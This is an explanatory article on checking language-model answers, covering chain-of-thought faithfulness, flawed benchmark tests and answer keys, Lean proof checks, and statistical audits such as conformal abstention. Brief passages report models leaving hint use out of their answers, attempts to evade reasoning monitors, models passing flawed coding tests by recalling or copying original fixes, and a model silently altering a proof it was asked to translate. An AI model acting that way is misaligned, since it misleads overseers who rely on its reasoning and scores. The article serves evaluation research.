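Research reviewed in *Lie to Me* (2026) suggests that models trained to reason at length do better on such tests. One study found that QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were substantially more faithful than models without that training. That study used only one kind of hint, an opinion from the user, on one set of questions. Another study found that written reasoning was often unfaithful on ordinary questions without planted hints. Good results on tests with hints are therefore weak evidence that a model's reasoning is faithful in general.

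The result also depends on where researchers look for an admission. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before a separate final answer, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studies open-weight models in which the two diverge. A model may acknowledge the hint in its reasoning but leave it out of the answer, which may be all the user reads. A classifier or another language model usually decides whether a passage contains an admission of using the hint, and the measured rate can change depending on which one is used.

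Other replies question how much it matters if a model doesn't mention the hint. A work cited in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning it. For instance, the hint might lead a model to examine option A first, and the model might then reach A by the steps it writes down. Its account would be accurate but incomplete. In a 2025 post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Von Arx, Deng and colleagues argued that reasoning can be highly informative even if it counts as "unfaithful".

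What written reasoning can reveal also depends on how much the model needs it. In the corrupted-reasoning test, a model may ignore a planted mistake because the question is easy enough to answer without the reasoning. When a task is too hard to do without written steps, the model must do much of its reasoning in those steps. Another work cited in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent* found that models struggle to evade monitors in such cases.

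In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) examine the model's internal states, as Parcalabescu and Frank recommend. At each token of the reasoning, their method translates the states of successive layers into words, showing how ideas emerge and pass from layer to layer before they appear in the text. A classifier then uses these traces to detect where the reasoning becomes unfaithful. The researchers report that the method also works on other datasets and types of model. But the classifier must be trained on reasoning labelled as faithful or unfaithful. If those labels come from tests that compare outputs, the classifier learns to predict the results of those tests, and Parcalabescu and Frank's objection applies to the labels.

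## How reliable are tests, proofs and reference answers themselves?

To measure how many errors a check misses, researchers need labels that mark each answer right or wrong. Those labels come from answer keys, tests, proof checkers, documents or experts, and any of these can be mistaken. Each also covers only some of the ways an output can be wrong.

| Ground truth | What it establishes | What it leaves open | Main cost |
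|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | The final answer matches the recorded one | Whether the key is right, and whether the reasoning was sound | Experts write and check the key, after which each comparison costs almost nothing |
| Unit tests, which run parts of a program on chosen inputs | The program gives the required results on those inputs | Its results on other inputs, and whether the tests fit the task | Engineers write and review the tests |
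| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from its assumptions | Whether the statement means what the user intended | Someone translates the problem and the proof into a formal language |
| Retrieved document | A particular source supports the answer | Whether the source is right, complete and up to date | A search, then a comparison by a person or a fallible judge |
| Expert judgement | A qualified person found no error | Errors the expert missed | Hours or days of an expert's time for each answer |

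People can quote a document accurately and still draw a false conclusion from it. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to a report reposted on SoylentNews, Thomas Bloom's website listed the problems as open, but Bloom explained that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed.

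Expert judgement can cover questions that have no answer key or test, but it is slow. In early 2026, a challenge called First Proof set ten research-level mathematics problems for AI systems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that proofs for such problems are hard to verify without expert review. Scientific American reported that experts soon questioned several solutions that had looked credible at first, and that proper vetting would take days.

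Errors can also survive years of expert use. In a discussion archived by the Lean community (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard described a 1984 paper with more than 100 citations. Its surviving author had published a correction saying the theorems in the last section were probably true but their proofs were now incomplete.

### When one right sample is enough

An external check adds most to repeated sampling when the model is seldom right. If each sample independently has a probability $p$ of being right, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is right is

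$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each sample has a $p=1\%$ chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 63% for 100 independent samples and more than 99.99% for 1,000. A majority vote still fails if the model gives any one wrong answer more often than the right one. A verifier (an external check that accepts or rejects finished answers) can pick out the right sample however rare it is.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 samples from Llama 3 8B for each of 128 MATH problems and calculated coverage, the share of problems with at least one right sample. Coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000.

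They also tried three ways of choosing an answer without the key: a majority vote, the sample that a reward model (a model trained to score answers) rated highest, and a vote weighted by those ratings. Over the same range, the method that improved most rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. Extra samples turned up rare right answers but hardly changed which answer was most common.

Users need an answer key to reach the coverage figure for MATH, because nothing else identifies the correct samples. Coverage also counts lucky guesses. Pythia-160M, a very small model, had a coverage of 0.27% with one sample and 57% with 10,000. Guessing probably explains much of that increase, since many MATH answers are small whole numbers. Guessing matters less for better models. When Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct GSM8K answers from Llama 3 8B, they judged more than 90% of it valid.

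Tests can select a correct solution from many attempts at a coding problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems from GitHub, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% with one attempt per problem and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Repeated attempts could also save money. Five DeepSeek attempts per problem cost $10.80 for the whole set and solved 29.6%, while single attempts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and solved 26.7%.

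The later studies by Oh and Lee and by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also found that voting brought small or inconsistent gains.

A verifier that makes mistakes limits the gain from repeated sampling too. If it accepts every right sample but also a share $f$ of the wrong ones, the chance that an accepted sample is right is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

With $p$ and $f$ both at 1%, this is about 50%. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that one passes, but a passing sample is still as likely to be wrong as right. If $f$ falls to 0.1%, the figure rises to 91%. Difficult problems therefore need the strictest tests, because right samples are rare and can be outnumbered even when only a small share of wrong ones pass.

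### Correction with and without outside feedback

A model can also use a verifier's result to revise its answers. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, then reviews all its answers without a verifier. It corrects 5 of the 20 wrong answers but changes 8 of the 80 right ones to wrong ones, so its score drops to 77. If a verifier instead sends back only the wrong answers and the model corrects the same 5, its score rises to 85.

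In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues found that models of the time struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) compared self-criticism with external verification on puzzles and planning problems whose solutions a program can check. GPT-4's results fell when it criticised its own solutions and improved when a sound verifier checked them. Most of the improvement remained when the verifier only prompted GPT-4 to try again, without explaining the mistake, so much of the benefit came from knowing which answers to keep.

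Models trained to reason at length often recheck their own steps, which partly removes this weakness. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed the same mistakes in a model's own output and in the user's message. Models without reasoning training often corrected the user's mistake but left their own, which the study calls a "blind spot". Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake helped a great deal, so these models could often find their own errors when prompted to look.

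However, *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that a mistake in a reasoning model's first step made a wrong final answer much more likely, even though the model had many later steps in which to correct it. The 2026 tests by Mancoridis and Hitzig are another reason to be cautious about self-review in newer models.

### How often are the tests and keys wrong?

Outside feedback can be faulty. Brown and colleagues found defects in two of the test collections they used. OpenAI audited two others in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists corrections to a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Some counts in the table are calculated from the published figures.

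| Benchmark | What the reviewers examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | The tests for all problems | 11.3% had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same program |
| CodeContests | 122 problems with known correct Python solutions | The tests for 35 (29%) rejected a correct solution |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 problems, all of which OpenAI's o3 had failed at least sometimes | 82 (59.4%) were seriously flawed |
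| SWE-bench Pro | 731 tasks, with a closer review of 286 | 200 (27.4%) or 249 (34.1%) were broken, depending on the reviewers |
| FrontierMath | All 350 problems | 147 (42%) needed correction or removal |

The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified, but the audit left out 362 problems. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set, because the audit looked at problems that models had failed, and faulty tests cause failures. The flaws remained even though three experts had reviewed each problem before it entered the set in 2024. Finding them took at least six engineers per audited problem, or a minimum of 828 individual reviews.

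In 49 of the flawed problems, the tests required details that the task description didn't mention. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that used another name failed. In another 26, the tests covered functions that the description left out. One description mentioned a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked whether two others were fixed.

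A model can pass a flawed test by remembering the original solution, so a pass doesn't show that it worked out the solution itself. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. For one task, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly call for, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced it. All the leading models in OpenAI's study could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks.

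OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation after its second audit. By the audit's two counts, only 66% to 73% of the tasks were sound, but the best model had passed 80.3%. That model must therefore have passed faulty tasks amounting to at least 8% to 14% of the benchmark. Some tests were too lenient and accepted incomplete solutions, which was the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks according to human reviewers and 4.1% according to the review led by AI agents. The model may also have copied solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

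*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. Part of the difference from OpenAI's figure may come from definitions, because a task with lenient tests is broken but still solvable. The choice of tasks also affects what an audit finds. The audit of SWE-bench Verified started from problems that o3 had failed, so it was likely to find tests that were too strict and miss those that were too lenient.

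Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems, which often take a researcher hours or days to solve. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The next month, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the set. Because this is more than a third, some of these problems may have had less serious errors, but scores on the original set still need to be treated with caution.

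A wrong reference answer can make a better model look worse. Brown and colleagues' tests included one GSM8K problem whose reference answer was wrong. Some of Llama 3 8B's samples matched it, but none of the 10,000 samples from the larger Llama 3 70B did.

### Proofs with and without a computer check

A proof checker such as Lean avoids many of these problems, because it accepts a proof only if every formal step follows. About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's mathematics release of 6 October 2026 had a Lean version. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that an unreleased model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and that the published results took an average of about three hours of intensive computation each.

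The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts. A wrong sign had invalidated a central argument in one of the three and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems. But Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

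Lean would have rejected a faithful translation of the argument with the wrong sign, because the next step doesn't follow. For proofs without a Lean version, readers depend on experts to notice such a slip. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT quoted by Infobae, expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority, which have no Lean check. The three withdrawals don't show how much higher the error rate is in that group, since measuring the difference would require experts to examine manuscripts with and without Lean checks.

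The extra work of formalizing a proof can be modest for a capable model. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports OpenAI's figures that its model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, and 17 to formalize and verify the solution. All ten results in an earlier OpenAI release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, came with a Lean certificate.

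A Lean certificate does not show that the written proof it was translated from is correct, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. In one example, they gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of the true statement that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x\ge-1$, and asked for a Lean version. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. The model used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, instead of translating the proof faithfully, and Lean accepted the result.

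Bastounis and colleagues found less obvious differences between OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean code. At one point, the written proof bounds the first $m$ derivatives of a function using $m+4$ derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem uses $m+5$, so it proves a weaker result. Elsewhere, both a bound and the argument for it differ. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

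The mismatch matters less to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. They can rely on the Lean proof if its formal statement matches the problem, though a person or a tool like claimcheck has to confirm that separately. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's bound with $m+4$ derivatives can't rely on a Lean proof of a different bound.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, so none can guarantee a faithful translation of every text. An expert can still check a particular translation.

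### How wrong labels distort the results

Suppose 10% of a model's answers are wrong, and random mistakes flip 5% of the labels. If $e$ is the true error rate and $f$ the share of flipped labels, the apparent error rate is

$$e(1-f)+(1-e)f=0.095+0.045=0.14$$

The model appears to be wrong 14% of the time, but about a third of these apparent errors (0.045/0.14) are correct answers. The table shows how that share grows as the true error rate falls.

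| True error rate | Apparent error rate | Share of apparent errors that are right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 10% | 14% | 32% |
| 2% | 6.8% | 72% |

Wrong labels also make good detectors look worse than they are. If 10% of answers are truly wrong, a detector that flags exactly those answers has a recall of only 68% and an AUROC of 0.84 when measured against the faulty labels.

Counts of self-consistent errors are especially sensitive to wrong labels, because right answers tend to be unanimous. Suppose a model answers 2,000 questions, 1,800 of them correctly. Its samples agree on 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, which gives 1,620 unanimous right answers and 60 unanimous errors. If 5% of the labels in each group are flipped, 81 unanimous right answers are counted as errors, while 57 of the 60 unanimous errors keep their correct label. Unanimous answers would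 then make up 49% of the measured errors, when the true figure is 30%, and most of the apparent self-consistent errors would be right answers.

In practice, mistakes in labels are rarely random. A test that accepts only one function name, for example, rejects every correct program that uses another. An answer key can also contain the same misconception as the model's training text. If the model repeats it, the wrong answer is marked correct, and repeated sampling doesn't reveal the mistake either.

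## How can a few verified answers show whether consistency can be trusted?

Most users can verify only a small share of a model's answers. If they check only the answers where the samples disagree, because those seem most likely to be wrong, they won't learn how often the unanimous answers are wrong.

Suppose a company has answers to 10,000 questions and has drawn ten samples for each. All ten samples agree on 7,000 questions. Reviewers verify the answers to the other 3,000 and find 1,100 errors. The total number of errors could still be anything from 1,100 to 8,100, because nobody has verified the 7,000 consistent answers. The reviewers know the check's precision, about 37%, but not its recall.

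If doctors biopsy only patients with a positive scan, they can't tell how many cancers the scan missed. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language models and shows how verifying a random sample from every group solves the problem.

### Auditing each agreement group

The company could learn more from 500 verified answers than from those 3,000:

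1. Divide the answers into groups by how many samples agree.
2. Pick answers at random within each group and verify them.
3. Calculate each group's error rate, with an interval for the uncertainty.
4. Multiply each rate by the group's share of all answers, and add the results.

The counts in this table are invented.

| Samples that agree | Answers | Verified | Wrong | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
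| All ten | 7,000 | 300 | 12 | 4% | 2.3–6.9% |
| Seven to nine | 2,000 | 100 | 25 | 25% | 18–34% |
| Fewer than seven | 1,000 | 100 | 60 | 60% | 50–69% |

The overall error rate is

$$0.7\times 4\%+0.2\times 25\%+0.1\times 60\%=13.8\%$$

Step 4 matters because the reviewers checked a larger share of the doubtful answers. Without the weights, 97 errors in 500 answers would give an estimated error rate of 19.4%.

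Let $w_j$ be group $j$'s share of all answers and $e_j$ its error rate. If reviewers verify $n_j$ of the group's $N_j$ answers, the variance of the overall estimate is about

$$\sum_j w_j^2\,e_j(1-e_j)\left(\frac{1}{n_j}-\frac{1}{N_j}\right)$$

In the example, this gives a margin of about 2.4 percentage points either way.

The audit also estimates how many errors the consistency check misses. An error rate of 4% among 7,000 unanimous answers means about 280 errors, a fifth of the estimated total of 1,380. The interval is wide, from about 160 to 480 errors, so a company that mainly cares about these errors should verify more unanimous answers.

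Choi and colleagues tested this kind of audit on multiple-choice questions with known answers, grouping the answers by the model's stated confidence instead of by agreement. The stated confidence was often far too high, but this didn't bias the accuracy estimate because the researchers used it only to form the groups. GPT-5.5 answered 80.54% of the questions correctly on the MMLU-Pro test. In 5,000 simulated audits of 200 answers each, the estimate's typical error was 4.56 percentage points when the researchers verified equal numbers from each group, and 2.46 points when they verified the same proportion of each. Equal numbers did worse because many of the checks went to very small groups.

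A plain random sample of 200 answers would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, so grouping by confidence improved the estimate only about as much as labeling 50 more answers would have. For someone who relies on consistency, the main benefit of grouping is a separate error rate for the unanimous answers.

Audits of this kind can change a result a great deal. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) used an automated pipeline to classify 19,405 publications, looking for legally regulated predictors in decision-tree models. A person then checked 1,000 of the publications without seeing the AI's labels. Based on this audit, the paper multiplied one of the pipeline's main counts by 0.415.

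### No errors in 300 answers

Suppose reviewers verify 300 random unanimous answers and find no errors. The true error rate is probably low, but it needn't be zero. If it is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ answers is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

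If 300 verified answers contain no errors, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the rule when a trial with more than 30 participants has found no cases of a suspected side effect.

A 1% error rate among 7,000 unanimous answers would still mean 70 errors. Lowering the upper limit on the error rate to 0.1% requires 3,000 verified answers without an error. One error among 300 verified answers raises the limit to about 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%.

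The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for patients of different ages. If only 40 of the 300 answers concern tax law, the limit for tax law is 3/40, or 7.5%. A user who asks mostly about tax should use that figure.

The 300 answers must be a random sample. If reviewers take the first 300 in the file, or skip those that are hard to verify, the limit applies only to answers like the ones they checked.

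The labels must also be right. If a reviewer notices only half of the errors, the limit doubles to about 2%. Seeing the model's answer first may make a reviewer more likely to accept it, which is a reason to hide it where possible. Right answers can also be labelled wrong. In *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (2026), people checked 60 decisions by a language model judge. The judge had accepted no wrong answers but had rejected ten of the 26 right ones, each time because of a different wording, name or unit.

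### Conformal abstention

An audit measures the error rate of a fixed group of answers. Users can also start with the error rate they will tolerate and look for the level of agreement that achieves it. Below that level, the system replies "I don't know". *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) sets this threshold using a small collection of questions with known answers.

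Let $L_n(\lambda)$ be the share of $n$ labelled questions on which the system would give a wrong answer if it required at least the agreement $\lambda$. For a target $\alpha$, the method chooses the lowest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}L_n(\lambda)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

The extra $1/(n+1)$ comes from assuming that the system will get the next question wrong. With 200 labelled questions and a target of 5%, the threshold must leave at most nine wrong answers. With fewer than 19 labelled questions, the target can't be met even with zero errors, so the system never answers.

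The method guarantees that the chance of a wrong answer to the next question is at most $\alpha$, provided the labelled questions and the new one are exchangeable. Questions are exchangeable if they were equally likely to arrive in any order, as when they are drawn at random from the same source.

The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. If the system answers only half of the questions, a 5% target allows up to 10% of its answers to be wrong. The guarantee also holds on average over possible sets of labelled questions, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low.

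*Pause and Reflect* (Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to majority votes among 16 samples. It used 200 labelled questions and repeated each test with 20 different sets. The table shows average results for a target of 5%. MATH-Hard is the most difficult part of MATH, whose competition problems are harder than the school problems in GSM8K.

| Questions and model | Accuracy when it always answers | Share of questions answered | Accuracy of those answers | Wrong answers, out of all questions |
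|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-Hard, Qwen3-8B | 53.6% | 39% | 90.1% | 4.0% |
| MATH, Qwen3-1.7B | 71.3% | 58% | 92.4% | 4.5% |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 82.3% | 65% | 94.2% | 3.9% |
| MATH, Qwen3-14B | 88.0% | 73% | 93.4% | 4.9% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-14B | 89.2% | 87% | 95.5% | 4.0% |

The averages all meet the target, but on MATH-Hard about one in ten answers that reached the user was wrong. Gu and colleagues also weighted the votes with a reward model. For the DeepSeek model, this raised the share of questions answered from 65% to 80% at the same target.

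Self-consistent errors limit how low the target can go, because no threshold can remove a wrong answer that all the samples share. On 35 of 1,300 MATH questions (2.7%), all 16 samples from Qwen3-14B agreed on an answer that the automatic grader rejected. When Gu and colleagues set a target of 2%, the system declined every question in 90% of the tests.

At least 24 of those 35 answers were right. The grader had rejected −0.25, for example, because the reference answer was written as −1/4. The true rate of unanimous errors was therefore at most 11 in 1,300, or 0.8%, and a better grader might have made the 2% target achievable.

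### Prediction-powered inference

A language model can judge thousands of answers for the price of a few human labels, but its mistakes bias estimates based on its judgments. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) combine many model predictions with a few trusted labels, a method they developed for sciences such as astronomy and ecology.

Let $f$ be the judge's verdict on an answer and $y$ the human label, each 1 for wrong and 0 for right. The judge rates $N$ unverified answers $\tilde x_i$ and $n$ verified answers $x_i$. The estimated error rate is

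$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(\tilde x_i)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_i)-y_i\bigr)$$

The first term is the error rate according to the judge. The second term is the judge's bias on the verified answers, and subtracting it corrects that error rate.

Suppose the judge marks 9% of 10,000 unverified answers as wrong. People verify another 400 answers, chosen at random, and find 48 errors (12%), while the judge marks 32 of the 400 as wrong (8%). The judge's figure is 4 points too low on the verified answers, so the corrected estimate of the error rate is 9% + 4% = 13%.

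The gain in precision depends on how often the judge and the people disagree about individual answers. If 28 of the judge's 32 warnings are correct, the judge has missed 20 errors and raised four false alarms. The 95% margin of error is then 2.4 points, compared with 3.2 points from the 400 labels alone. Reaching 2.4 points without the judge would take about 685 labels.

A poor judge makes the estimate less precise. If it marks 40 answers as wrong and only 12 of them are, the margin grows to about 4 points. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives less weight to a less informative judge. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) explains that, with the right weight and enough data, the interval is never wider than the one from the labels alone.

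With few labels, the weight is hard to estimate. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests using a judge only if the squared correlation between its scores and human scores is at least about 0.4, and calls a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. The two judges in the example have squared correlations of about 0.47 and 0.03. His software requires at least 15 human labels, and he demonstrates it on three models with 80 answers each and 25 human labels.

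Arawjo warns against running statistical tests on uncorrected judge scores, even when the judge agrees closely with people. For many measures, the risk of a false finding in his simulations was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". A small bias in favour of one system can cause such a finding, because even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant with enough judged answers.

Choi and colleagues found that using a judge seldom reduced the number of human labels needed. They used an older correction, which estimates how often the judge accepts right and wrong answers and adjusts its overall acceptance rate accordingly. Even under favourable assumptions, only six of 56 pairs of judge and model on MMLU-Pro needed fewer human labels than a direct audit. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have required four times as many human labels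 as a direct audit. A judge that accepted every answer would have been right 80.5% of the time, so 84% accuracy is weak evidence that Claude Sonnet 5 can spot errors.

This doesn't contradict the result for PPI++. The older correction uses human labels only to measure the judge's mistakes, while prediction-powered inference also uses them as direct evidence of the error rate and can fall back on them if the judge is poor.

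Human preferences are harder to predict than factual errors. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose the same winner as people in 68.34% of comparisons between chatbots. The researchers trained classifiers to predict when the model would agree with people, so they could filter out its less reliable predictions.

Reviewers can also check more answers where the judge is weak. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates that this saves the most when the judge's quality varies widely between groups and the group it judges well is large. The judge may do badly on unanimous answers, because if it shares the model's misconceptions, it will approve the same errors. Estimating its bias separately for unanimous answers avoids assuming that it judges every group equally well.

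Agreement can also replace the judge's verdict. But it can't make the estimated error rate of unanimous answers more precise, because those answers all have the same agreement score.

The standard formula requires reviewers to choose which answers to verify independently of earlier results. If they look for more answers like the errors they have just found, the estimate may be biased. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes recent extensions that allow for such choices.

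### When the model, topic or input format changes

Both methods, like the simple audit, assume that the verified answers represent the ones the user will rely on. To test what happens when the questions change, Gu and colleagues chose the threshold using one set of mathematics problems and applied it to the other, with a target of 5% and votes weighted by a reward model.

| Model | Set on GSM8K, used on MATH | Set on MATH, used on GSM8K |
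|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.3% wrong | 5.9% wrong |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 15.0% wrong | 0.8% wrong, 36% of questions answered |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 34.1% wrong | Declined every question |

Gemma's error rate on the harder MATH problems was nearly seven times the target, partly because it made 4.6 times as many errors there as on GSM8K. Each error was also 1.7 times as likely to pass the agreement threshold, so the threshold caught a smaller share of errors. Qwen3-1.7B's error rate stayed close to the target because the two sets were about equally hard for it.

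Gu and colleagues used 25 labelled MATH problems to set a new threshold for Gemma, which reduced its error rate on MATH from 40.9% to 6.1%, below the 10% target. With the new threshold, the system answered only 19% of the questions.

A confidence threshold chosen for one model can fail for another, even on the same questions. Choi and colleagues found that all eight models they tested on MMMU-Pro, a set of questions with images, were overconfident. Average stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 10 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 and by almost 60 for the worst model. A rule that accepts answers with a stated confidence of at least 90% would therefore let through very different shares of errors, depending on the model.

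The format of the input matters too. No judge reduced the number of human labels needed on the image questions in MMMU-Pro, whereas six pairs did on the text questions. The two sets also differ in content, so the images may not be the only reason. A switch from typed invoices to scans could have a similar effect on agreement, and even 300 correct answers about typed invoices would not show whether an image encoder loses digits in the scans.

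After any such change, reviewers can verify a fresh random sample of unanimous answers. If their error rate has risen to 5%, a sample of 60 will contain at least one error about 95% of the time. But at an error rate of 1%, it will still contain at least one 45% of the time, so reviewers who find a single error should verify more answers before concluding that the rate has risen.

### Matching the check to the error

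The errors found in an audit also help in choosing further checks. If most of the 12 unanimous errors in the first example came from misread scans, the company should compare numbers with the original pages before paying for a second model.

| Kind of error | What repeated samples usually show | Cheapest check able to reveal it | What can still hide the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | Different answers | Draw five to ten samples and compare their meanings | The model strongly favours one guess |
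| Shared misconception | The same wrong answer, often from other models too | Look up the claim in a reliable source, or recalculate it | The source contains the same mistake |
| Lossy input | Often the same wrong answer | Decode the tokens and compare them with the original text; for an image, compare a transcription with the page | The model guesses the missing detail correctly in the transcription |
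| Mistranslation | Often the same wrong meaning | Compare numbers and units with a program; for other errors, use an independent back-translation | The back-translator restores the original meaning |
| Unsupported claim | Sometimes the same claim in every sample | Compare each claim with the source using a small entailment model | The model misses a condition elsewhere in the source |
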